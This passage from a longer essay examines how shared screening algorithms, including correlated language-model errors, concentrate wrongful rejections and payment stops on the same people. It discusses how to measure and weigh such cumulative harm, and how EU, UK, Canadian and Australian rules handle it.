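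These datasets consist of recordings, texts and pictures, and one person may have supplied several of them. They show that competing systems fail on the same material, but this does not yet show that the same customers lose out.

### Four thousand rejections, or twenty-one

The pymetrics data come closer to measuring this because they follow real people. Between December 2018 and December 2022, about 3.4 million applicants made 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. But 84% of the applicants applied only once. Just 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% of them that Bommasani and colleagues reported as rejected from all ten positions is about 21 people.

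The evidence is firmer for people who applied to fewer positions. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four, about 10%, or some 3,600, were rejected from all four. The average position rejected 41.8% of its applications, so if rejections were independent, we would expect about 3% (0.418⁴) to be rejected from all four. This benchmark is rough because rejection rates vary between positions. The study's comparison uses each position's actual rejection rate, and for every number of applications tested, more people were still rejected from every position they applied to than chance would predict.

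Every applicant seems to have been acceptable to at least one model. The researchers asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models, and obtained results for 939 people. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a further simulation, people applied to positions with applicant pools similar to those of the positions they had really applied for. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. So concentration here mostly meant a longer search, though someone who gives up after five applications may never reach the employer that would have accepted them.

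None of these rejections was necessarily an error, since a person who is unsuited to banking should expect several banks to turn them down.

### Evidence that errors can be nearly independent

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 big US companies between 2019 and 2021. The number of applicants with no callbacks did not differ significantly from what independent decisions would produce (p = 0.69). Among applicants with ten applications, 3.2% received no callbacks, against an expected 6.4%.

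The companies used a mixture of recruiters and software, presumably from various vendors. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one central vendor. The comparison is weak evidence for this, however. No fictional applicant sent exactly the same résumé everywhere, so the researchers treated résumés as one person's if they shared a name and traits such as race, gender, age group and club memberships. The economists had also designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that make the same real person fail repeatedly. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, and independent recruiters would also repeatedly reject a weak one.

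A study of an aid programme in Afghanistan provides a better test, because it compared methods on the same real households and had an independent judgement of who qualified. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) covers 535 households in poor villages. Village rankings and a follow-up survey had identified 146 of them as "ultra-poor" and eligible for help. The paper tests how well three other methods would have found those 146: a list of each household's possessions, a survey of its consumption, and software that analysed its mobile phone records.

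None of the methods was very accurate. Of the 146 households, the possessions list missed 75, the consumption survey 80 and the phone software 84. Their errors overlapped roughly as much as chance would predict. The possessions list and the phone software missed 43 of the same households, about the number expected if their errors were independent (75 × 84 ÷ 146). The possessions list and the consumption survey missed 49 of the same households, against an expected 41. Overall, Aiken and colleagues found that two methods' wrongful exclusions overlapped by 51% to 65%, against about 55% by chance. Wrongful inclusions overlapped by 15% to 27%, against about 20% by chance.

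The likely reason is that the methods relied on different information. A family's phone calls reveal little about whether it owns a sewing machine. This fits the idea that systems built from the same components tend to fail on the same people. It also suggests that a household wrongly refused on its phone records could ask for an assessment of its possessions, with roughly even odds of a different answer. However, the sample is small, and the decisions were simulated because the programme had already chosen its households by other means.

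### Does a shared system shut out more people?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Buying from different vendors may not prevent it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of over 350 language models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

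The researchers also had 20 language models rate real résumés for a simulated job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for that job, but using different vendors evidently helped much less than one might expect.

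Hedden and Raghavan think results like this alarm people for the wrong reason, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms choose. They add that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all, even if all firms rank applicants the same way. Once the first firm hires its top choice, that person leaves the market and the runner-up becomes the next firm's top choice.

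The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the studies by Toups and by Bommasani, objects that a shared screening algorithm still denies some people any human consideration. Hedden and Raghavan reply that applicants usually gain little from being considered by a recruiter if they don't get the job, though they allow that an interview may provide practice or encouragement.

The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of their case. With the number of jobs fixed at 30 for 60 applicants, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when firms shared a single model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. But firms that shared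 a model were worse at finding the best candidates.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the argument depends on the number of places being fixed. They concede that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, people would be more likely to find work when firms used different algorithms. They dismiss this case because it implausibly assumes that diverse algorithms create extra jobs.

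Bans, account closures and stopped payments normally have no quota to fill. Suppose a million honest people apply for an account at each of three banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the banks err independently, all three will refuse about 125 people (0.05³ of the applicants), who are left without an account. If the banks share one system that makes the same errors at each, 50,000 people are left without one. The homogenization ratio is 50,000 divided by 125, or 400.

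Both arrangements produce 150,000 wrongful refusals. With independent errors, about 142,600 people suffer at least one, so sharing a system spares roughly 92,600 people from being wrongly refused at all. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much worse three refusals are than one. For a bank account, it seems fairly clear that three are much worse, because someone refused everywhere cannot receive wages, while someone refused once can apply elsewhere.

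In benefit checks, flagging one family spares another only when the number of checks is limited. In HMRC's first rollout, staff suspended claimants as the flight records produced matches, so flagging one family did not spare another. Under the redesigned process, HMRC capped new enquiries, at first at 50 a week. If a family it has already cleared takes one of those places, another family escapes an enquiry that week. A repeated flag then mostly shifts the burden between families, as in hiring, although HMRC could still reduce wrongful enquiries by choosing better. The Afghan programme also resembles hiring, since it had a limited number of places and a household wrongly left out made room for another.

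Even with a fixed number of places, the same people might lose out every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent hiring algorithm responds to things that change, such as new qualifications and recent performance, and that a collection of different algorithms might also exclude the same people repeatedly. Their reply is reasonable for jobs, but less reassuring for a family whose nearest airport is Dublin or a courier whose face the software has trouble recognising, because neither can do much to change the result.

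One advantage of using a single algorithm for every decision is that its flaws are easier to find and remove. Correcting one faulty rule at a shared vendor could protect the customers of every bank that uses it from that error, whereas with twenty separate systems someone would have to find twenty faults.

### How the measurement goes wrong

All these measures require knowing which decisions concern the same person. Bommasani and colleagues point out that privacy rules often prevent organisations from linking their records. Even a single company may hold a customer under two account numbers. An audit that treats these as two people can undercount repeated errors, and one that merges two customers with the same name can overcount them. Auditors also ordinarily sample decisions, which makes repetition hard to find. A random 1% sample can give a good estimate of the error rate, but if a customer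 has suffered five wrongful stops, the chance that two or more of them appear in the sample is about one in a thousand. To find repetition, auditors should sample people and examine every decision about each of them.

The true outcome is often unknown as well. If the payments company learns of only a random tenth of its wrongful stops, the variance-to-mean ratio in its records falls from 1.7 to 1.07, so the errors look almost random even though they are as concentrated as before. Relying on complaints distorts the data further, because a persistent customer may report every error and a discouraged one may report none. Counting all stops instead of only wrongful ones overstates the concentration, because a real fraudster should be stopped repeatedly.

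Concentration is also harder to detect over short periods. In the unequal version of the payments example, the ratio would be about 1.04 after a month with four checks, 1.7 after a year and 4.7 after five years, if the same customers remained at high risk. A company that tested a new rule for a month could honestly report that errors looked random. Most pymetrics applicants appear in the data only once, so no measure of repetition can be applied to them.

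Unequal exposure makes errors look concentrated when they are not. Suppose that every check has the same 0.2% error rate, but a tenth of customers go through 275 checks a year and the rest only 25. The average is still 50 checks, yet the ratio rises to about 1.2 because busy customers have more chances to be unlucky. The remedy is to compare each person with their own expected count, e(i), which is the sum of the error rates of the checks they actually went through:

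adjusted ratio = average of (X(i) − e(i))² ÷ e(i)

In this example the adjusted ratio returns to about 1.0. The busy customer is still stopped more times, which matters when adding up harm, but the rule applies to that customer in the same way as to anyone else. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the pymetrics study by calculating each applicant's chance of universal rejection from the positions that person had chosen.

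Correcting for exposure can also remove too much, because earlier decisions may affect exposure. People who find work stop applying, so employers have probably already rejected those who reach ten applications more often than most. In the Netherlands, a place on the tax administration's fraud list could lead to closer checks of a parent's later applications. If an assessor treated those extra checks as ordinary exposure, the resulting errors would seem expected for someone checked so often, even though an unproven suspicion had caused the checks.

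## Adding up the harm to one person

Counting errors gives every error the same weight. If a bank wrongly withholds $300, a customer with savings may barely notice, while another may miss her rent. To compare the two, an assessor must convert the adverse actions against each customer into an amount of harm, and can't decide how to do that from statistics alone.

### Which losses count

Money and time are the easiest losses to add. The tenant whose rent payment the bank wrongly stopped might pay a $50 late fee and a $35 overdraft fee and spend three hours on the phone. If an hour of her time is worth $20, the mistake cost her $145, far more than the $10 that the payments company assumed. The overdraft also led a lender to refuse her a car loan. If another lender charges her $600 more, and there was an even chance that the first would have refused her anyway, it is reasonable to count half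 of that, or $300.

Loss of access is harder to quantify because it depends on what else the person can use. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar et al., 2023) uses a measure from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision that controls later opportunities a bottleneck. A bottleneck is more severe the more people and opportunities it affects, and the closer it comes to an absolute bar. By this standard, losing one's only bank account is severe, unlike losing one of three shopping accounts.

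Distress and reputation have no market price. Ryan, the former teacher whom Instagram wrongly banned under its child-exploitation policy, feared that the police would come to his door. An assessor could grade such distress from 0 to 3, but adding the grade to a sum of money requires converting it to dollars, and people will disagree about the dollar value of a month of that fear. Keeping separate totals avoids this problem until someone has to rank two people, one of whom lost more money while the other suffered more distress. An assessor might also count the same loss twice. If festivals stop booking an artist after a ban, the assessor might enter her lost income under both money and reputation, although she lost it only once.

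### Measuring a loss against a default

Every loss needs a point of comparison. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure harm as a fall below a default, such as what is customary in the situation. If u is how well off the person is after the action, u′ is how well off she would have been under an alternative, and d is the default, then:

harm = the smaller of d and u′, minus u (or zero, if that is negative)

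The action must also have caused the outcome, and if there were several alternatives, the comparison that gives the largest harm counts. The paper's example is a $100 restaurant bill with a customary tip of 20%. A diner who has only $5 in cash and leaves all of it does not harm the waiter, because she could not have left more. If she leaves only $1, the harm is the missing $4. If she has $30 and leaves $20, there is no harm, although the waiter would have liked the other $10. By the same reasoning, a bank does not harm someone by refusing her a premium card, but it probably does by closing her only account.

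The amount of harm depends on the default, so it matters who sets it. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can take a medicine that keeps him stable, worth 0.5 on a scale from death (0) to full health (1), or have surgery that usually cures him but kills him with a small probability p. If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the surgery an expected p, so the surgery looks better. If the default is his present condition, the medicine does no harm and the surgery an expected 0.5 × p, so the medicine looks better. A platform could similarly choose a default in which nobody is entitled to an account, and then no ban would count as harm. The default therefore has to come from what people in the user's position can reasonably expect, not from the company's terms of service.

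The causal part of the definition gives a technical reason to assess all the decisions about one person together. Suppose a tenant owes $1,200 in rent, has $800 and expects two payments of $400 each, and the bank wrongly stops both. Either payment would have covered the rent, so each stop caused her to miss it, and adding the harm of the two decisions counts the missed rent twice. If she had started with only $400, she would have needed both payments, so neither stop on its own would have caused the missed rent. The two stops would have caused it jointly, which the definition allows. Adding up the harm one decision at a time therefore gives double the true harm in the first case and none in the second, while starting from what happened to the tenant gives the right answer in both.

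### Over what period, and whether harm fades

Harm to one person has to be totaled over some period of time, and calendar years are a poor choice because they can split a run of errors. If someone is wrongfully stopped three times in December and three times in January, each year's total shows only three of the six stops. A rolling twelve-month total includes all six.

Older harm could also count for less. If the effect of each stop halves every six months, the nurse's twelve monthly stops add up to about 6.9 units instead of 12 at the time of the twelfth stop. But losses fade at different rates. Irritation may pass within days, while a late card payment can stay on a credit report for years.

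Correcting the error does not necessarily end the harm. *Family Instability and Material Hardship*, which uses a US household survey that began in 2008, found that the appearance of a source of instability harmed households more than its disappearance helped them. If that holds for suspended benefits, a family that receives its back payment is still somewhat worse off than if the money had never stopped. The comparison is loose, because when instability ends, households are not usually repaid everything they lost, but it is a reason not to count the harm as zero from the day staff release the money.

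### Savings and dependants

At the 2025 rates, a two-child family lost £43.30 for each week that HMRC suspended its Child Benefit. A family with £400 to spare could have covered the loss for nine weeks, but one with £200 would have run out in the fifth. HMRC made the same decision about both and later repaid both in full.

Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's income hurts about the same at any income, so harm can be measured by the drop in the logarithm of income. Suppose a household lives on $1,000 a month and a bank holds back three payments of $300 in the same month. The first hold cuts its money from $1,000 to $700, the second from $700 to $400 and the third from $400 to $100. By this measure, the third hold does almost four times as much harm as the first. For a household with $5,000 a month, the third does only about 1.14 times as much. Each additional hold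 therefore does much more harm than the last to people with little money, provided that the holds overlap. If staff release each payment before the next one is due, the household starts again from $1,000 every time.

A decision does more harm when the person affected has dependants. If three children live on their mother's income and a bank stops it, four people have less to live on, but the bank's records list only one customer. An assessor can count each member of the household or give the mother's losses more weight, but doing both counts the children twice.

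### Three ways to add

The simplest scale gives each wrongful stop one unit of harm, so seven stops are seven units. On an accelerating scale, harm might grow with the square of the number of stops, so seven stops are 49 units and the seventh adds 13. A threshold scale assigns no harm until something serious happens, such as missed rent, and then assigns a large amount.

The payments company makes 100,000 wrongful stops in the year whether risk is equal or uneven, but total harm differs between the two cases if each customer's count is squared. The average squared count equals the variance plus the square of the mean, and total harm is that average times the number of customers. If all customers face equal risk, total harm is 1,000,000 × (0.0998 + 0.01), or about 110,000 units. If 2% of customers face a high risk, it is 1,000,000 × (0.172 + 0.01), or about 182,000.

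| How harm grows with a person's stops | Equal risk | 2% face high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 100,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Power of 1.5 | 104,000 units | 128,000 units |
| Square | 110,000 units | 182,000 units |
| Square root (each stop hurts less than the last) | 97,000 units | 84,000 units |
| Threshold at one stop | 95,300 people | 75,600 people |
| Threshold at three stops | 150 people | 6,500 people |

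If harm grows with the square of the number of stops, the 20,000 high-risk customers suffer about 65% of the harm from 40% of the stops. But if people get used to being stopped, so that harm grows only with the square root, the uneven case causes less total harm. The threshold scale can also favor either case. Concentrating the errors spares nearly 20,000 people if a single stop is enough to make someone miss the rent, but harms over 6,000 more if it takes three.

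A drawback of the accelerating scale is that the total depends on how the company counts. If one fault blocks three payments in the same minute, the customer's harm is 9 units if the company counts three stops and 1 unit if it counts one incident. A threshold tied to a real event, such as the customer missing her rent, avoids this problem, but the company has to find out whether the event happened.

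### Evidence that repeated losses hurt more

Each further loss plausibly does more harm than the last, because one loss uses up the savings that would have absorbed the next. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Financial Shocks* (2017) reports that almost 60% of US households had at least one shock in 2014, such as lost income or a major repair, and that over half of them struggled to make ends meet after the most expensive one. *Financial Shocks and Financial Well-Being* (Bufe, Roll and colleagues, 2021) found that households short of ready money tended to suffer more from shocks, though some kinds of ready money protected them better than others.

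This is indirect evidence, because it compares households that had different amounts of money. To show acceleration, researchers would have to follow the same households through several shocks of similar size and find that the later ones did more damage. Job losses and broken boilers are also much larger shocks than a payment that arrives a day late.

Shocks can also lead to further losses. Grinstein-Weiss and Bufe, in a brief for the CFPB, note that research has linked shocks to skipped bills, forgone medical care and food insecurity. A skipped bill brings a late fee, and an untreated illness may cost someone a week's wages.

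Research on how being short of money changes people's thinking suggests another mechanism. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* reports that people who had just lost income gave more weight to the present over the future, while a steadily low income had no such effect. Someone in that state might take an expensive loan to get through the week and then be worse off when the next stop comes. But the finding is about impatience, and its link to lasting hardship is a guess.

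Administrative burden, the work of finding out what went wrong and fixing it, may shrink with repetition. By her sixth stop, the nurse knows which number to call and which payslip to send, but she may also be more tired of doing it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

There is a fairly strong case that harm accelerates when stops overlap and the person has little money. A simple sum is probably more accurate for brief, well-separated stops on people with savings. Squaring is a convenient assumption, so a company that reports only the 182,000 figure would be claiming more than anyone knows.

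### Total harm and priority for the worse off

Even if everyone agreed on how much each person had suffered, they could still disagree about which outcome was worse. Utilitarians care only about the total. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit tests this view on a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having a healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to the city, where the children's levels of well-being would be 20 and 10, or to the suburbs, where they would be 25 and 9. The total is higher in the suburbs, at 34 rather than 30, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child with the handicap.

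One reason to choose the city is what Parfit calls the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Someone who chooses the city for this reason must think that one unit of benefit to the second child matters more than five to the first. The view includes no rule for how much extra weight the worse off should get, and Parfit accepts that people can only use their judgement.

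A utilitarian can accept everything above about accelerating harm. If a third stop really hurts more than the first, the total already includes the difference. The Priority View adds a moral weight to that suffering, so an assessor who squares the harms should know whether the squaring represents the customer's extra suffering or its extra importance. Otherwise the assessor may count the same increase twice.

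People who suffer more errors are not always worse off than people who suffer fewer. An importer whom the bank wrongly stops ten times a year may have a far better life than a cleaner whom it wrongly stops once. Parfit distinguishes between being worse off at a particular time and being worse off over a whole life, and a bank knows little about whether its customers are worse off in either sense.

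The Priority View does avoid what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. The payments company could remove all inequality in its errors by stopping every customer as often as it stops the nurse. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this change would be better in one way, even though it would help nobody, while a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

### A rule that each person can accept

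The philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases his account of right and wrong on what people can justify to one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he holds that an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether a person can reasonably reject a principle depends on how their objection compares with the objections other individuals would have to the alternatives. In his view, many small complaints can't combine to outweigh one serious complaint. For example, he argues that it would be wrong to leave an innocent person suffering electric shocks to spare millions of viewers an interruption to a televised match.

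The nurse could use this test to object to the rule that stops her every payday. If the alternative is that every other customer pays a few cents more a year, no single one of them has a complaint as strong as hers, however many there are.

Refusing to add complaints can also give strange results. Parfit imagines that Blue and a million other people will all die at 30. We can let Blue live to 70, or let everyone, including Blue, live to 35. If we compare people one at a time, Blue's 40 extra years seem to outweigh the five that each other person would gain, so we should choose the first option. Parfit thinks that conclusion is clearly false. The payments company could face a milder version. Suppose its engineers have time to fix either a fault that wrongly stops one customer ten times a year or a fault that wrongly stops 1,000 customers nine times each. Fixing the first would be perverse,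 and most people would say so because the second affects far more customers.

Adding up the harms to one person is less disputed than adding up harms to different people. Scanlon's restriction applies to combining different people's complaints, so the nurse may still present her twelve stops as one complaint, and a utilitarian would add them up too.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012) explain in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* why the boundary between people matters. Albert, a child with poor sight, has an even chance of full sight and an even chance of somewhat worse sight. A stranger who could prevent both outcomes may reasonably choose not to intervene and tell Albert that this was the best bet for him. If the possible gain would instead go to another child, Bob, while the risk of loss stayed with Albert, the stranger could only tell Albert that he had to bear the risk for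 Bob's sake, which is a much weaker justification.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that neither utilitarianism nor the Priority View accounts for this difference, because both give Albert's possible gain the same weight as Bob's. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that giving priority to the worse off is itself a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives.

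A fraud check is like Albert's gamble when it protects the same customer it sometimes inconveniences, but it is like the case with Bob when the nurse loses her paydays to keep other people's accounts safe.

### Risks beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Philosophers distinguish between judging a rule ex ante, by the risks it gives each person beforehand, and judging it ex post, by what happened to each person afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a blameless driver kills him. Ex post, Bob has a stronger complaint than anyone a driving ban would inconvenience, so judging by outcomes seems to forbid driving. Ex ante, his risk was tiny and the benefits were large, so he could not reasonably have objected.

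In the payments company's equal-risk year, every customer can expect 0.1 wrongful stops and gets some protection from fraud in return. Nobody has much reason to complain beforehand, though 150 people end up with three or more wrongful stops. In the uneven year, high-risk customers can expect two wrongful stops each and everyone else about 0.06, so the high-risk customers can object before the year begins. Judged by outcomes alone, however, a customer with three wrongful stops has the same complaint in both years, whether bad luck or a bad rule caused them.

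The two viewpoints become more alike once the company starts counting each customer's stops. Many people think a city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for each pedestrian killed, but may not forbid a driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see. At the start of the year, the company doesn't know which customers are high-risk. By a customer's third stop, it knows with near certainty that its rule will keep stopping her. Continuing to apply the rule to her is then more like refusing to brake, though the stakes are far lower.

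Philosophers disagree about which viewpoint is right. Scanlon first favoured judging by outcomes and later changed his mind. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, the nurse could complain about the stops and about never knowing on payday whether her money will arrive.

### Identifiable victims

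Psychologists have found that people react more strongly to concentrated risk than to the same expected harm spread thinly. Beckers and colleagues cite 1997 work by Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein, which suggests that people find it especially troubling to single out one victim to bear all the risk. Most people do not see a policy that is certain to harm one person as equal to a policy that gives each of 1,000 people a 0.1% chance of the same harm, even though the expected number of people harmed is one in both cases.

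Hoda Heidari and colleagues propose fixing this by replacing each person's probability of harm with a weighted one before adding. Their weights exaggerate small probabilities, as people often do, but this makes the spread-out policy look worse. If people treat a 0.1% risk as though it were 0.5%, the spread-out policy scores 5 and the policy with one certain victim still scores 1, which is the reverse of how people react to singling someone out. Beckers and colleagues also object, because people sometimes ignore small risks altogether. People drive without thinking about accidents, yet after the September 2001 attacks many Americans exaggerated the danger of flying and drove instead, and more people died as a result.

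Beckers and colleagues suggest summing everyone's harm, then adding a penalty, α, if a protected group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount, β. Someone must list the protected groups in advance, but a group can be as small as one person. The formula uses expected harm, so in the payments example, with one unit of harm per stop and β set at 1, it adds no penalty for the equal year. It adds one for the uneven year because high-risk customers have an expected harm of 2 units, against an average of 0.1.

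However, the penalty is a fixed amount that would be the same for one such customer as for 20,000. The company would also need to know each customer's risk beforehand. Beckers and colleagues present the idea as a sketch and say more work is needed to show how well it matches people's judgements. Even a perfect match would only describe how people feel about singling out a victim, and those feelings may be stronger for a victim with a name and a photograph than for an equally unlucky stranger.

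### Creel's argument about exclusion

In the abstract of her 2025 talk for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar*, Creel asks whether it is unfair to let an algorithm's quirks consistently exclude the same few people from important opportunities, and whether the answer depends on bias against a group.

Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, which comes from an unpublished manuscript. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject (in Scanlon's sense) that arrangement if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just move it to others. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

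Hedden and Raghavan also dispute the idea that screened-out applicants never had a chance. A team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They consider the philosopher John Broome's view that when something can't be divided, people should have chances of getting it in proportion to their claims, with equal chances for equal claims. They reply that job applicants differ in merit, so perhaps the strongest candidate should simply get the job. Even if the fair chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the better one for certain would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

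These replies work well for jobs but poorly for wrongful stops. Honest customers have equally good claims to their own money, and they don't need a lottery because all of them can have it. The strength of their complaint then depends mostly on Creel's condition that there be an easy alternative. The Child Benefit case met this condition because HMRC could have spared thousands of families, without shifting the burden to others, by keeping its employment check at the start. The excluded have a weaker case when the only way to spare some people is to let much more fraud through.

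### When protecting the worst-hit raises total harm

Utilitarians can object that helping the people who suffer the most errors may increase total harm. Suppose the payments company exempts its 20,000 high-risk customers from the rule that keeps stopping them. This prevents 40,000 wrongful stops, which would have done $400,000 of harm at $10 each, but lets through 300 more frauds of $2,000, which cost $600,000. On a simple sum, total harm rises by $200,000.

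If harm grows with the square of a person's stops, the high-risk customers' stops cause about 118,000 units of harm, or $1.18 million, and the exemption reduces total harm by about $580,000. The objection therefore fails by its own standard, and a utilitarian who believes harm accelerates this way would grant the exemption.

If the simple sum is right, the answer depends on who pays for the fraud. If the company refunds the victims and raises its fees, each of its million customers pays 60 cents. The nurse, whose twelve stops cost her $120 a year, has a far stronger complaint than any of them, so the exemption is better under Scanlon's test even though the total harm is higher. A prioritarian would agree if harm to the high-risk customers should count at least 1.5 times as much as harm to others, which it might if most high-risk customers were poor.

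If the victims bear their own losses, someone who has lost $2,000 has a stronger complaint afterwards than the nurse. The fraud victims are then the worst hit, and protecting them means keeping the rule. Judged beforehand, though, each customer faces only a 0.03% chance of losing $2,000, which is again an expected loss of 60 cents.

The extra frauds might also all hit the exempted customers' own accounts, which the rule no longer protects. Each customer would then face a 1.5% chance of losing $2,000, an expected loss of $30, to avoid stops that cost the average high-risk customer $20. No one would lose money for anyone else's benefit, and on these figures most of them would be better off keeping the rule. The nurse would be better off without it, so the company could offer the exemption only to customers with a record like hers and let them decide.

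## Finding what existing rules count

The payments company would need each customer's record to offer the nurse that exemption, and few laws require it to look at one. Most rules on automated decisions set out classes of seriousness and attach duties to the more serious ones. To find out what a rule counts, a reader can first identify what it classifies, which may be a system, a use of a system, a decision or the effect on a person, and then check what would move a case into a higher class. Words such as "repeated" and "ongoing" need particular care because they may describe a company's violations or a fault across a whole service rather than what keeps happening to one customer.

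### High-risk uses in the EU

Most systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk are high-risk because of the use intended by the provider, the company that develops the system. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include deciding who gets public benefits and scoring people's credit. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III, and adding a human reviewer cannot exclude it. The law firm Jones Day explains in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark.

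As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The technical standards were late, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

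Under the EU AI Act, software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if a case handler makes the decision. The European Commission reasons that a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, as happened to families in HMRC's checks. But the Act covers only AI, not software that just follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's method of dividing annual income by 26.

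Fraud checks at banks are mostly outside the high-risk class too. The draft guidelines count bank accounts and payment services as essential, but this matters only when a system judges whether someone is likely to pay what they owe. A tool that mainly detects financial fraud is not high-risk under the credit-scoring entry, even if a lender later uses its output to assess credit. Tools that detect money laundering are also outside that entry unless they are used to assess credit as well. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply to the software that stops the nurse's transfers, however often it stopped them.

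Providers can also exempt a listed system that does only minor work, meaning that it performs a narrow procedural task, improves something a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human judgement, or prepares for a later assessment. Any one of these is enough, without a separate test of how much harm the system might do. A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

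The Commission lists spotting incomplete forms and returning them to applicants as a task that could qualify for the exemption. Suppose a system doing this misreads a woman's single-word name as a missing surname. It may return her form every time she applies, until she misses a deadline. Because the Commission wants the exemption read narrowly, an authority could object that the system now affects the outcome. But the provider decides whether to claim the exemption before any of this happens, based on the task.

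The guidelines require a provider to classify several modules as one system if they jointly influence a decision. This prevents the provider from escaping the rules by splitting a benefits tool into five modules that each look harmless. The requirement does not extend to combining separate decisions about the same person.

Article 27 of the Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These organisations are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems. They must describe how often they will use the system, which categories of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them. An assessor could use this information to estimate how many errors one person might suffer, but the article does not require this estimate. The EU's AI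 Office must write a template questionnaire for these assessments and could include a question about repeated effects on the same person.

Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An incident counts if it leads to such harm "directly or indirectly", so knock-on losses can count too. The list does not include several small harms to one person. If a single fault caused them all, a lawyer might argue that it was one malfunction with a serious combined result, but the definition does not settle whether this would count.

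### Significant effects in data-protection law

Data-protection law comes closest to rating harm by person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal effect on someone or "similarly significantly" affect them. Because the effect depends on a person's circumstances, the article can protect one person but not another who receives the same decision.

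In 2018 the EU's privacy regulators endorsed guidelines on what counts as a significant effect. One factor is whether the effect is prolonged or permanent. The guidelines give the example of someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans and goes further into debt. A single advert would hardly be significant, so the example depends on repetition. However, it concerns advertising, and the guidelines do not explain how to combine several refusals or suspensions.

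In 2023, the EU's highest court widened the idea of an automated decision to include calculating a credit score, if a lender relies heavily on the score. When one score leads many companies to refuse the same person, that person can therefore challenge the score with the company that calculated it. The total harm from the refusals still goes uncounted.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. The new articles keep the test of a legal or similarly significant effect but make such decisions easier to justify, except when they use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation making such a decision must tell the people affected and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can specify kinds of decision that do or do not have a similarly significant effect. They could try to use this power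 to cover repeated payment holds without a new Act of Parliament.

### Severity scales for government systems

Canada's four impact levels, described earlier, apply to a federal department's whole project, but the severity of a single decision largely determines the level. At Level III, the effects tend to be ongoing, which describes the result of one decision, such as a long loss of income. An assessor would have to interpret that wording loosely to cover a series of short losses.

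Departments must also monitor their systems for unintended outcomes, and a careful department might find repeated errors that way. Departments must redo the assessment if the system's functions or scope change, but a client's fifth wrongful suspension would not trigger this requirement.

A different problem with Australia's scale is that it combines how bad a harm is with how many people it reaches. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps government agencies choose among five levels, from insignificant to severe, for risks such as discrimination and loss of access to services. In its examples, minor discrimination affects "a small number of individuals", while severe harm is "widespread" and affects broad segments of the public.

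An agency that follows these examples closely could underrate disastrous harm to a few people. Robodebt would presumably rate as severe because it reached so many people. If the government had raised the same debts against only 200 people, the examples would suggest a lower level, although each person would owe just as much. The agency that wrote the examples describes them as illustrative, so an assessor may depart from them, but none of the examples mentions repeated harm to one person.

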